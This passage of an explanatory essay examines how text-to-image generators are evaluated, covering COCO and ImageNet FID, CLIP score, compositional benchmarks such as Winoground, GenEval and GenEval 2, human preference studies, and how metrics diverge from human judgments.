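*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, the Parti paper, tests a program that answers each COCO caption with an existing image instead of a generated one. A network trained to match images with text converts the caption and every available image into lists of numbers, and the program returns the image whose numbers best fit the caption's. The program searched COCO's training photographs in one test and Parti's training images in the other.

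| Images | COCO FID |
|---|---|
| COCO training photographs, chosen at random | 2.47 |
| COCO training photographs, chosen to fit the captions | 6.82 |
| Parti's training images, chosen to fit the captions | 17.97 |
| Parti's generated images, zero-shot | 7.23 |
| Parti's generated images, after training on COCO | 3.22 |

The images from Parti's training data score 17.97, worse than GLIDE, DALL-E 2 and Imagen, even though no model generated them. Choosing images by caption worsens the score somewhat, perhaps because the program returns the same picture for several similar captions, which reduces variety. But the same method worsens the score by only about four points when it chooses from COCO's own photographs. Most of the remaining 11 points probably come from the source of the images, which need not look like COCO photographs and may include drawings or product shots.

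COCO FID rises whenever a set of generated pictures differs from amateur snapshots of everyday settings, even if each picture flawlessly shows one well-lit subject against a plain background. A model can therefore lower its FID by making its pictures more cluttered and ordinary.

Something like this may explain why people rated CogView2 lower after Ding and colleagues trained it further on COCO, even though its FID fell from 24.0 to 19.2 after 2,500 steps and to 17.5 after 7,500. In that test, 92 people judged pictures for 50 COCO captions. They scored each picture's clarity, texture and relevance to the caption from 1 to 5, scored it overall from 1 to 10, and picked the best picture for each caption.

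Ding and colleagues guess that the extra training taught CogView2 to imitate COCO's complex scenes, while the judges preferred pictures of isolated subjects. The blurred scores are consistent with this. At a blur radius of 8, FID fell from 17.2 to 10.4, which is a larger percentage drop than without blur, so the training must have changed the layout or large shapes and not just the texture. But the judges' taste may not be the whole explanation, because Ding and colleagues also found the new pictures less accurate.

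The 6.5-point drop is more than twice the drop from DALL-E 2 to Imagen, and it would look like a substantial advance on a chart of COCO FID.

### The correlation of −0.900

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of −0.900 between a model's success by COCO FID and its success with human judges, meaning that models that did better by FID tended to do worse with people. The correlation would be near 1 for a perfect metric and near 0 for one unrelated to human preference.

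The number comes from comparing nine "models" on 100 COCO captions. The nine were three networks, Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, each run at guidance scales of 3, 6 and 9. The judges, friends and colleagues of the researchers, ranked the nine pictures for every caption, and the researchers converted the rankings into a win rate for each model. For FID, they counted the model with the lower score as the winner of every comparison, so the FID win rates reflect only the order of the nine scores, not the size of the gaps between them.

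Kirstain and colleagues had expected no correlation, because FID doesn't take the prompt into account. They suspect that guidance explains the negative correlation they found. Stronger guidance makes pictures more vivid, which people tend to like, but also less like COCO photographs. If so, the correlation mainly shows that FID gives worse scores to a setting people prefer. It is weak evidence that FID ranks different networks backwards, since the test included only three, and one of them, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, is a retrained version of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

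*SDXL* (2023) provides better evidence about a new network. SDXL succeeded Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 and came with an optional second network, the refiner, that improves local detail. When people picked their favourite of four pictures, they chose SDXL with the refiner 48.44% of the time and SDXL without it 36.93%, against 7.91% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6.71% for 2.1. Together, the two SDXL versions were chosen 85% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random picks. However, SDXL had the worst FID of the three generations on COCO.

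SDXL has a worse FID on COCO than the earlier Stable Diffusion models. The researchers plotted FID at a range of guidance scales, so one badly chosen setting is unlikely to explain the result. Sample size might explain part of it, because they used 10,000 images per model, and at that size the bias was about 3.7 points for Muse and may differ between Stable Diffusion models. But even if correcting for it gave all three models the same score, FID would still not have shown an improvement that was obvious to the people in the study.

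### The guidance that gives the best FID

An image generator gets its best FID when its pictures vary about as much as real photographs do. Suppose one feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among real photographs. A model without guidance gets the mean right but has a standard deviation of 1.2, partly because some of its pictures are malformed. Moderate guidance reduces the standard deviation to 1, and strong guidance reduces it to 0.7. By the one-feature formula, the FIDs are 0.04, 0 and 0.09. Strong guidance scores worst even if it removes the last malformed pictures and makes every other picture look better.

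GLIDE's published FID of 12.24 comes from a guidance scale of 1.5, half the scale that did best with human judges. Nichol and colleagues measured how much guidance matters to people by having them compare pictures in pairs, once for realism and once for how well they matched the caption. They converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess:

| Model size | Guidance scale | Elo for realism | Elo for caption match |
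|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million parameters | 1 (no guidance) | −131.8 | −136.4 |
| 300 million parameters | 4 | 28.2 | 70.9 |
| 3.5 billion parameters | 1 (no guidance) | −23.9 | −27.1 |
| 3.5 billion parameters | 3 | 133.0 | 140.5 |

If one entry is d points above another, its predicted win rate is

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The guided large model is 156.9 points ahead of the unguided one for realism, so it should win 71% of comparisons between them. Guidance outweighs a tenfold difference in size, since the small model with guidance should beat the large model without it 57% of the time for realism and 64% for caption match.

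Imagen's FID of 7.27 was obtained with an even lower guidance scale, 1.35, in the network that generates the first small image. Yet Saharia and colleagues write that Imagen normally uses relatively large guidance scales in all its networks, because these give a good balance between image quality and fidelity to the caption. Strong guidance pushes pixel values outside the permitted range of −1 to 1, which produces garish colours. To make large scales usable, they invented "dynamic thresholding", which rescales the values at every denoising step to bring them back into range. It helps most at very large scales, so the score at 1.35 probably reflects little of its benefit.

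In Imagen, weak guidance gives better FID mainly in the network that determines what the picture contains. In the network that enlarges the picture from 64 to 256 pixels, FID kept improving up to a guidance scale of about 7 to 10, and the published score uses a scale of 8.

The zero-shot scores for 2021 and 2022 thus come from pictures that were made to match COCO's statistics and that few people would have chosen to look at. If OpenAI had scored GLIDE at the guidance scale people preferred, its FID would have been higher and the break in the record smaller. Diffusion models also had one more way to lower their scores, because the older GANs had no guidance setting to tune.

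### Below the floor on ImageNet

ImageNet provides a cleaner test of saturation than COCO. The generator receives one of 1,000 class names instead of a caption and makes 50 images of each class. FID compares these 50,000 images with ImageNet's training photographs. The 50,000 validation photographs can be scored the same way, which gives a reference FID for real images. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the validation photographs and many recent generators with the same software, which removes most differences in protocol. The real photographs got an FID of 1.68, while twelve of the earlier entries in the paper's main comparison scored lower. The best of these, BAR-L, scored 1.01.

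A score below 1.68 does not prove that the metric is faulty. That floor includes random error from the limited sample and any real difference between the two sets of photographs, so a perfect imitation of the training set might also score below it. Yang and colleagues used FID as a training objective to find out how low it could go.

The obstacle was that a reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, while a training step can handle only about a thousand. When the researchers computed FID on single batches, training made it worse, raising it from 3.31 to 3.84 for a small generator. Their solution was to keep running averages of the feature statistics. At each step the generator makes 1,024 images, and the program updates the mean:

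new mean = 0.999 × old mean + 0.001 × mean of the current batch

It does the same for the averages needed to compute the covariance. It then calculates FID from these long-running statistics but updates the generator based only on the current batch. The same small generator reached an FID of 0.81, and larger ones reached 0.72. This training used only the means and covariances of the photographs' features, not the photographs themselves.

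### The six-network ratio

Yang and colleagues needed a second measure to check whether the images had improved as much as FID suggested. They computed the Fréchet distance with six networks: Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. Raw distances from different networks are not comparable, so they divided each one by the distance that real photographs get:

ratio = distance(generated, training) ÷ distance(validation, training)

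The final score is the average of the six ratios. Validation photographs score exactly 1.00. A ratio of 2 means the generated images have twice the Fréchet distance of real ones. Since the formula gives a squared distance, the unsquared distance is about 1.4 times as large.

The table shows two generators, pMF-H and JiT-H, before and after the extra training. One version of the training minimised FID alone, and the other minimised the distances measured with Inception, SigLIP2 and MAE together.

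| Images | FID | Six-network ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| pMF-H, original | 2.29 | 6.87 |
| pMF-H, trained on FID | 0.72 | 4.86 |
| pMF-H, trained on three networks | 0.77 | 1.89 |
| JiT-H, original | 1.97 | 7.66 |
| JiT-H, trained on FID | 0.72 | 10.18 |
| JiT-H, trained on three networks | 0.75 | 2.65 |

The best ratio at 256 pixels is 1.89, from a generator with a slightly worse FID than the record of 0.72. At 512 pixels, the same kind of training lowered the ratio to 1.81.

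The 1.89 overstates the generator's quality, however, because three of the six networks were used in its training. Its ratios average 1.09 on those three, close to real photographs, but 2.69 on the other three, including 5.77 on CLIP. The improvement is still real by this test, since the original pMF-H averages 6.09 on the three networks left out of training. But the lead over earlier systems is smaller than the six-network ratios suggest. REPA-E, the best of those systems, has a six-network ratio of 3.04 and averages 3.33 on the same three networks.

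Yang and colleagues point out that the ratio depends on which networks they chose and still treats the features as Gaussian. One or two networks can also dominate a simple average. For pMF-H trained on FID, SigLIP2 and CLIP contribute 72% of the total.

### What people preferred

Because the ratio could also have blind spots, Yang and colleagues ran a preference study. Seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes on pairs of image grids. Each grid held nine pictures of the same ImageNet class, and voters chose the grid with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. They preferred images from the retrained generators to images from the originals, but they preferred real photographs even to the best generator's images.

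That generator was pMF-H trained on three networks, with an FID of 0.77, less than half the floor. Yang and colleagues did not run this test on the version with the record FID of 0.72, but when they inspected smaller models themselves, training on FID alone seemed to give worse pictures than training on newer networks. The test had only seventeen voters, and nine pictures reveal little about variety. The researchers also used the sampling settings with the best FID, and settings chosen for human taste might have narrowed the gap. Still, the voters did not prefer these images to the photographs, although FID had ranked the images higher.

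The failure was more obvious in a separate stress test, in which Yang and colleagues trained a small generator on Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times higher than usual. The generator reached an FID of 2.09 and an Inception Score of 660, while real photographs score 232. But its pictures had unnatural colours and visible flaws, and its six-network ratio was 50.66.

### Records that only FID can see

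An FID chart would show JiT-H's fall from 1.97 to 0.72 as a large advance, although its six-network ratio got 33% worse over the same training. Some of that worsening may come from using fewer network passes, since the original JiT-H uses 200 per image and the retrained one uses one. This cannot be the main cause, though, because the version trained on three networks also uses one pass and has a ratio of 2.65.

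FID can also make an advance look like a small setback. The ratio is 61% lower for the pMF-H trained on three networks than for the FID-trained version, but FID is higher, at 0.77 compared with 0.72.

Subtracting the floor before taking the logarithm no longer works, because an FID of 1.16 minus a floor of 1.68 is negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. An analyst could go back to raw FID, but below the floor it measures how much more closely generated images match Inception's statistics than real photographs do.

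On ImageNet, a large difference in FID still usually identifies the better generator if nobody has trained on the metric. Among the generators that Yang and colleagues tested before any extra training, those with FIDs above 2.5 have ratios between 9 and 16, and those below 1.2 have ratios between 3 and 4.4. But a small difference may mean very little. LightningDiT and a version of Drift-L have FIDs of 1.42 and 1.43, but their ratios are 4.57 and 10.51. To judge a recent record known only from its FID, readers therefore need a second measure and need to know whether Inception features were used in training.

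### FID alongside other tests

Researchers have kept reporting FID despite these problems. Yang and colleagues describe it as the de facto standard for image generation, especially on academic benchmarks such as ImageNet. For text-to-image models, researchers have responded by adding other tests. *SDXL* recommends relying on human evaluators. Kirstain and colleagues propose using prompts from real users instead of COCO captions, and a score trained on human preferences instead of FID.

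*Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (2024), a paper on speeding up diffusion models, uses both old and new evaluation methods. One table reports COCO FID from 30,000 prompts at 256 pixels, and another reports it from 10,000 prompts at 512 pixels with a smaller reference set, so scores can't be compared between the tables. The human preference study instead uses 128 prompts from PartiPrompts, a more varied collection than COCO that was released with Parti. People compared pictures for each prompt and judged their appearance separately from how well they followed the prompt.

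## Prompt fidelity and composition: CLIP score and its successors

Suppose a text-to-image model draws a perfect cat for the prompt "a dog" and a perfect dog for the prompt "a cat". Both images are wrong, but the set still contains one dog and one cat, so its FID is the same as if both were right.

*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, the Parti paper, also measures prompt fidelity, meaning how far an image shows what its prompt asked for. A captioning network describes each image, and the description is compared with the prompt. On CIDEr, a measure of how similar two texts are (higher is better), Parti's images scored 83.9. The random COCO photographs behind the FID floor of 2.47, which had not been matched to the captions, scored 4.8. COCO's photographs scored 108.3 when paired with their own captions.

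### Adding the prompt to the Fréchet distance

The dog-and-cat example comes from Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), who proposed a repair in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*. Their measure, cFreD, compares the real and generated images that belong to the same prompt. One image per prompt is too few to compute a mean and covariance, so cFreD assumes that the features of prompts and images together follow a Gaussian distribution. It then estimates from all the pairs how image features change with the prompt. With a single feature for each prompt (x), real image (y) and generated image (g), the formula becomes

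cFreD = (mean of y − mean of g)² + (cov(y, x) − cov(g, x))² / var(x) + (s_y − s_g)²

Here cov is the covariance, and s_y and s_g are the standard deviations that remain once the prompt is known. Let the feature be 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, in both prompts and images. All the means are then 0 and var(x) is 1. The covariance with the prompt is 1 for the real images and −1 for the swapped ones. The prompt fully determines the feature in both sets, so the last term is 0. Therefore cFreD = 0 + (1 − (−1))² + 0 = 4, whereas the FID is 0.

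Koo and colleagues compared several measures with human preferences on three sets of prompts. They report squared correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement on a straight line:

| Prompts | Image sources compared | cFreD | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| PartiPrompts | 4 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| COCO | 9 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Squaring a correlation removes its sign. On HPDv2, CLIP score ordered only 15.6% of model pairs the same way people did, so its squared correlation of 0.63 reflects strong disagreement.

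The PartiPrompts test, and apparently the HPDv2 test, favours every distance-based measure, because Koo and colleagues used the image that people liked best for each prompt as the reference. A popular model therefore supplied many of the references, so its images were bound to be close to them. The researchers also chose cFreD's networks after trying every combination of 43 image networks and 43 text networks, and they report those comparisons on PartiPrompts. The COCO test is more independent, because its references are COCO's photographs and its human rankings come from a public leaderboard. On that test, cFreD ordered 67% of pairs correctly and FID 42%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. cFreD therefore improved on FID but is too unreliable to show when a break happened.

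Reporting FID and CLIP score together does not solve the problem. When Koo and colleagues tuned a weighted sum of the two on COCO, it ordered 60% of pairs correctly there but only 30% on HPDv2.

### How CLIP score works

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP score in *CLIPScore* to grade machine-written captions for a given photograph. Text-to-image researchers use it the other way round, with the caption fixed and the image under test. CLIP turns the caption into a list of numbers c and the image into a list v of the same length, and the score depends on the angle between them:

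CLIP score = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

If both lists are scaled to length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries. The version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues used produces lists of 512 entries, but this example uses two. With c = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0.96, −0.28), the cosine is 0.576 − 0.224 = 0.352, and multiplying by 2.5 gives a score of 0.88. Hessel and colleagues chose 2.5 because cosines in practice run from about 0 to 0.4, and this factor stretches that range to about 0 to 1.

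Many papers leave out the scaling factor. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) notes that published scores cluster around 0.75 or around 0.3 for this reason alone. Other papers multiply the cosine by 100. These differences are easy to correct if a paper states its scale, but the effect of switching to another version of CLIP is harder to correct because each version embeds captions and images differently.

CLIP score is good at detecting the wrong object. Hessel and colleagues tested it on captions with one noun replaced by a plausible alternative, such as "bicycle" in place of "motorcycle". It scored the true caption higher 87% of the time, against 50% for guessing. CLIP score was a sensible choice for early text-to-image models, which often failed to draw the requested object at all.

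### Same words, different picture

"A red cube on a blue sphere" and "a blue sphere on a red cube" contain the same words but describe different pictures. A metric that only checks for red, blue, a cube and a sphere can't match each picture to its caption. To do that, it must also check composition, the correct combination of objects, attributes, counts and positions.

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built *Winoground* to test this. Each of its 400 items has two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A network passes the text test if it scores the right caption higher for both photographs. It passes the image test if it scores the right photograph higher for both captions, and the group test if it passes both of the others.

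| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50% | 88.50% | 85.50% |
| CLIP | 30.75% | 10.50% | 8.00% |
| Random scores | 25.00% | 25.00% | 16.67% |

The image test is the closest to how CLIP score is used to evaluate image generators, since it holds the caption fixed and compares pictures. CLIP does worse than chance on it. A likely reason is that CLIP gives the same photograph the higher score for both captions. That always fails the item, whereas random scores sometimes get both captions right.

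Some items test more than composition. According to work cited in *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5% require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. These items can't explain CLIP's result, because even if CLIP had failed all of them, its pass rate on the rest would be at most 15.4%, still below chance.

A much larger test gives a milder result. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) showed networks a photograph with two captions, the correct one and one with two parts swapped, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". On more than 50,000 such cases, where guessing would get 50% right, CLIP got 62% right for attributes, 56% for spatial relations and 61% for verbs.

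They attribute the weakness to CLIP's training, which rewards it for picking an image's caption out of a batch. The other captions usually mention different things, so CLIP can pick the right one just by recognising the objects. As evidence, they shuffled the words in the captions of standard image-search tests, and most networks still found the right images almost as often. Adding captions with the wrong word order to the training batches improved the results considerably.

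The same weakness can affect generators that use CLIP to process the prompt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point to earlier observations that these generators have trouble with relations, and they speculate that Imagen does better because it uses a language model instead. If so, CLIP score is least sensitive to the errors that CLIP-based generators make.

### Generators that use CLIP

CLIP score also favours models that use CLIP to select or steer their images, such as DALL-E with its best-of-512 selection. Suppose the CLIP scores of a model's images for one caption follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points on the 100-point scale. The highest-scoring of 512 images will be about 6 points above the average, and the highest-scoring of 16 about 3.5. Some of this gain is real, because the chosen images tend to fit the caption better, but if CLIP's errors account for half of the variance,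 they also account for half of the gain.

Parti reduces this problem by ranking 16 images per prompt with a different network, CoCa. Saharia and colleagues used no ranking for Imagen.

Using CLIP to steer image generation is riskier than using it to select finished images. For GLIDE, Nichol and colleagues tried nudging each image towards a higher CLIP similarity to its prompt as it was generated. This raised CLIP score more than classifier-free guidance did, but people preferred the images made with classifier-free guidance. Nichol and colleagues suspected that the nudging had produced images that fooled CLIP rather than matched their prompts better.

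A generator can have an advantage in CLIP score without any selection or steering. In *GenEval*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) measured CLIP score with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, the same version of CLIP that Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses to process its prompts. The score rose from 33.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses a different version, to 36.2 for 2.1. Composition also improved on a separate test, so the rise is not simply an artefact, but the shared network may have enlarged it.

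Generated images can get higher CLIP scores than real ones. Ghosh and colleagues used CLIP to find the images that best fit their prompts in LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. These scored 27.8, while images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 33.5. The ranking is largely fair, because the prompts include things few people have photographed, such as a blue cow. But a CLIP score above that of real images is no sign of realism, and researchers can't find the metric's ceiling by scoring real photographs, as they do to find FID's floor.

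### A CLIP-score trend across 2021 and 2022

OpenAI released CLIP in early 2021, so older GANs have CLIP scores only where someone computed them later. A chart of CLIP scores that starts with DALL-E can't show whether DALL-E broke from an earlier trend.

CLIP score's faults distort comparisons between 2021 and 2022 models in different directions. Selecting images with CLIP raises DALL-E's score in February 2021 and makes the later advance look smaller. DALL-E 2's reliance on CLIP features probably raises its score in April 2022 and exaggerates the advance. Imagen, a month later, has neither advantage, and much of its improvement is in relations and counts, which CLIP handles badly. Saharia and colleagues, who developed Imagen, warn that CLIP is ineffective at counting. A CLIP-score chart could therefore show the largest gain at DALL-E 2 even if Imagen improved composition more.

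Ghosh and colleagues' scores are more consistent because one team computed them all. The 2021 model minDALL-E, a small public imitation of DALL-E, scored 27.3. Stable Diffusion 1.5 (October 2022) scored 33.5, and version 2.1 (December 2022) scored 36.2. IF-XL (April 2023), an open model modelled on Imagen, scored 36.5, and SDXL (July 2023) scored 36.7. By these scores, text-to-image generation improved sharply in 2022 and then stalled.

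### Checking objects, counts, colours and positions

Ghosh and colleagues' own test, also called GenEval, does not show the stall. It has 553 prompts in six categories, such as "a photo of three apples" or "a photo of a dog right of a teddy bear", and a program checks each image in steps:

1. An object detector trained on COCO finds the objects and outlines them.
2. The program checks that the requested objects are present in the requested number.
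3. For positions, it compares the centres of the boxes around the objects.
4. For colours, it cuts out each object, makes the background grey and has CLIP choose the colour.
5. The image passes only if everything is right.

GenEval's overall score is the average pass rate across its six categories. CLIP works better in GenEval than in CLIP score because it processes one object at a time and doesn't have to interpret relations between objects. GenEval agreed with human judgments 83% of the time, compared with 80% for CLIP score and 88% between two people. Its lead over CLIP score was largest for counting, at 22 percentage points.

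| Model | Release | One object | Two objects | Count | Colour | Position | Two coloured objects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minDALL-E | 2021 | 73% | 11% | 12% | 37% | 2% | 1% | 23% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Oct 2022 | 97% | 38% | 35% | 76% | 4% | 6% | 43% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Dec 2022 | 98% | 51% | 44% | 85% | 7% | 17% | 50% |
| IF-XL | Apr 2023 | 97% | 74% | 66% | 81% | 13% | 35% | 61% |
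| SDXL | July 2023 | 98% | 74% | 39% | 85% | 15% | 23% | 55% |

From Stable Diffusion 2.1 to IF-XL, CLIP score rose by 0.3 points while the GenEval score rose by 11. Drawing a single object was almost solved by 2022. Drawing two objects improved most over the following year, and placing objects in the requested positions had barely begun to improve. Depending on the category it tracked, a chart could show a leap in 2022 or no progress.

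The step from 23% to 43% falls in the disputed period, but it is a poor measure of the field's progress. minDALL-E was far smaller than the DALL-E it imitated, so the best model of 2021 would probably have scored higher. The GANs of 2017 to 2020 also have no GenEval scores, so we can't compare the step with an earlier rate.

T2I-CompBench, another test from 2023, also relies on detectors and image-text matching, and it adds depth relations such as "behind". A language model wrote some of its prompts, and not all of them can be checked; one, for example, is about the complex flavours of an aged wine.

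### Human-checked scores from 2022 to 2025

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) has the best series on composition. Three annotators judged whether each GenEval image from eight models matched its prompt, and the majority decided. The table also shows the models' results on the paper's harder test, also called GenEval 2, where "parts" are the individual objects, counts, attributes and relations in a prompt. All scores are percentages, and every model received the original prompts.

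| Model | Release | GenEval, automatic | GenEval, human | GenEval 2 parts, human | GenEval 2 whole prompts, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Dec 2022 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 33.7 | 2.5 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | 53.5 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 4.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | June 2024 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 64.5 | 14.0 |
| Flux.1-dev | Aug 2024 | 62.9 | 73.1 | 67.0 | 15.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Oct 2024 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 67.8 | 14.3 |
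| Bagel | May 2025 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 71.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen-Image | Aug 2025 | 81.4 | 92.4 | 82.0 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Aug 2025 | 75.4 | 93.1 | 84.4 | 31.0 |

Human GenEval scores for composition rose very steadily, by 50.6 points in 32 months, or 19 points a year. By AI Impacts' formula, with the earlier rate measured from the start of the series, no new record is more than three months ahead of or behind its trend. On the logarithm of the error rate, the largest break is eight months, for Bagel.

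The series covers eight selected models and leaves out closed ones from 2023 such as DALL-E 3, so the best model available at a given date may have been better than the table suggests. It also starts in December 2022, after the supposed leap. Still, it shows that composition was far from solved after the leap, and that most of the improvement on these simple prompts came later.

### An automatic judge that drifted

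The score from GenEval's program rose only 30.6 points between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, so it missed about 40% of the improvement that people saw. The program also ranked Gemini below Bagel and Qwen-Image, although people ranked it first. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The program's score was within about three points of the human score for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points too low for the newest.

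The cause resembles a fault of COCO FID. The detector was trained on COCO photographs, where a dining table usually appears from above with chairs or people around it. It recognised a table drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labelled Bagel's table a bench, so the image failed. As generators moved away from COCO's style, the detector made more mistakes. The program is also likely to reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, because the boxes around the two objects overlap so much.

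Prompt rewriting can also create a jump in scores. Many recent systems expand a short prompt into a detailed description before generating the image. With rewritten prompts, Flux.1-dev's human score rises from 73.1% to 95.3% without any change to the image model. An analyst who switched from original to rewritten prompts in August 2024 would record more than a year of progress at once.

With rewriting, GenEval is saturated. Flux.1-dev and the three models of 2025 all score between 94.8% and 96.7%. Later work also finds that the automatic scores understate recent models. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval's program had failed and passed 190 of them. The review covered only failures, so it could not find images that the program had wrongly passed.

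Familiarity with a test can instead raise scores. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) warns that developers may tune models to a fixed set of prompts, even unintentionally, and generates new prompts instead. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) trains on prompts in GenEval's format. None of these training prompts match GenEval's 553 test prompts, but training on the format could still help, and the paper adds GenEval 2 partly for this reason.

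### GenEval 2 and questions to a vision-language model

Newer tests replace the detector with a model that answers questions about images. The simplest version, VQAScore, asks whether the image shows the prompt:

VQAScore = probability of the answer "Yes" to "Does this image show [prompt]?"

TIFA breaks the prompt into separate questions and reports the share of correct answers. Kamath and colleagues' Soft-TIFA also asks about each part of the prompt, but it averages the probabilities of the correct answers. If the prompt is "three pink pigs" and the probabilities are 0.95 for pigs, 0.9 for pink and 0.2 for three, the ordinary average is 0.68, while the geometric average, the cube root of their product, is 0.56. A single failure lowers the geometric average more, so it better reflects whether the image matches the whole prompt.

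Kamath and colleagues tested how often each measure scores a correct image above an incorrect one. With the same question-answering model, the rate was 94.5% for the geometric Soft-TIFA, 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. VQAScore also drifted. Kamath and colleagues ran it with three question-answering models released between August 2024 and September 2025, and with each one, its scores matched human judgments less closely on generators newer than that model. Soft-TIFA's decline was smaller, but it can still exaggerate an improvement. On whole prompts, it scores Gemini 10.8 points above Qwen-Image, while the gap in human judgments was only 4.2 points.

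GenEval 2 has 800 prompts with three to ten parts each. Its human scores show how all-or-nothing scoring changes the shape of a trend, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued for language models:

| Period | Parts correct, gain per year | Whole prompts correct, gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022 to Oct 2024 | 18.6 points | 6.4 points |
| Oct 2024 to Aug 2025 | 19.9 points | 20.0 points |

The share of correct parts rose at an almost constant rate, while the rate of progress on whole prompts tripled. As with the five-digit sums, the chance of getting all n parts of a prompt right is pⁿ, where p is the share of correct parts. Averaged over prompts with three to ten parts, this formula predicts that Stable Diffusion 2.1 completes 0.7% of prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 12% and Gemini 36%. In the human evaluation, the figures were 2.5%, 14.3% and 31.0%. The match is rough but close enough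 to explain the acceleration without a sudden change in the models.

The choice between the two scores also changes the size of a break. Qwen-Image is 1.7 years ahead of the trend on whole prompts but five months ahead on parts of prompts. Annotators checked about 400 images per model, so its whole-prompt score has a standard error of about two points, which is too small to explain the difference.

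The best whole-prompt score on GenEval 2 in these results is 35.8%, even with rewriting, so the benchmark is not saturated. Counting, positions and actions cause most of the errors. Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *FineGRAIN* that models often fail to draw the right number of objects in the specified colours. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) has two vision-language models score the same images on another test, OneIG-Bench, to guard against errors peculiar to one judge. It also averages scores over four images per prompt, because it finds that they vary noticeably with the random starting noise.

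### Parti's four sizes

The models compared so far differ in design and training data. Google's Parti allows a cleaner comparison because its researchers trained four sizes of the model on the same data and ranked the images from all four with the same network.

| Parameters | COCO FID | Fall in FID per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.10 | |
| 750 million | 10.71 | 22% |
| 3 billion | 8.10 | 13% |
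| 20 billion | 7.23 | 4% |

By FID, the last increase in model size brought almost no improvement. Subtracting the floor of 2.47 raises the last figure only to 6%. But when people compared the two largest models on PartiPrompts, they preferred the 20-billion-parameter model for realism in 56.8% of cases and for its match with the prompt in 62.7%. Its advantage was especially clear on prompts involving writing and symbols. In the Parti paper's examples, only the largest model writes "Welcome Friends!" and "Very Deep Learning" correctly on signs.

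The ability to draw legible text seems to appear suddenly, but this may be because a phrase counts as correct only if every letter is right. If a model draws each letter correctly 80% of the time, it gets all 14 letters of "Welcome Friends" right in 4% of attempts. At 95% per letter it succeeds in 49% of attempts, and at 99% in 87%. The researchers did not measure how often each model size spells correctly or have people compare the smaller sizes, so the improvement in spelling may have been gradual. FID could hardly have detected it in either case, since few COCO captions call for writing in the image and Inception was not trained to recognize text.

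The researchers found a second mismatch on Localized Narratives, which pairs COCO photographs with descriptions about four times as long as COCO's own captions. XMC-GAN, which was trained on that collection, has a better FID (14.12) than Parti (15.97), which was not. But the researchers judged Parti's images much better in both realism and match to the descriptions, and they warned against relying on FID alone.

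### A public bet on composition

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, bet a reader that image models would master composition by June 2025. DALL-E 2 had just failed at scenes such as a stained-glass woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's beak. The bet named five such prompts and allowed ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if a model got every detail right in at least one image for three of the five prompts.

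That September, Alexander declared victory based on images from Imagen. The available version did not generate people, so the images showed robots instead. Critics disputed the substitution and some of the details, and he withdrew the claim. In July 2025 he declared victory again, with images from OpenAI's GPT-4o that satisfied all five prompts.

The rules made a sudden result likely even if models improved gradually. If each image has a 2% chance of being completely right, and the attempts are independent, the chance of winning is about 5%. With a 5% chance per image it rises to 32%, with 10% to 77%, and with 20% to 99%. Near the threshold, small disagreements about what counts as right can also change the date of success by years. A lenient judge would say models passed this test three months after the bet, while a strict one would say they needed nearly three years.

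## Precision and recall: separating realism from variety

Composition tests judge images one at a time, so a model can pass them even if it draws almost the same picture every time. FID penalises repetition, but it combines repetition and flawed images into a single score. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, illustrated the problem with two GANs trained on handwritten digits. One drew realistic digits but left some of the ten out, while the other covered all ten but drew them badly, yet their FIDs were similar, at 32 and 29. Two GANs trained on portraits also had similar FIDs, at 65 and 62, although one made decent faces but too many dark pictures and the other made more varied faces with more visible flaws.

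A drop in FID over time can come from more realistic images, more varied ones, or both. Someone who looks at a single picture would notice only the improvement in realism.

### Two scores instead of one

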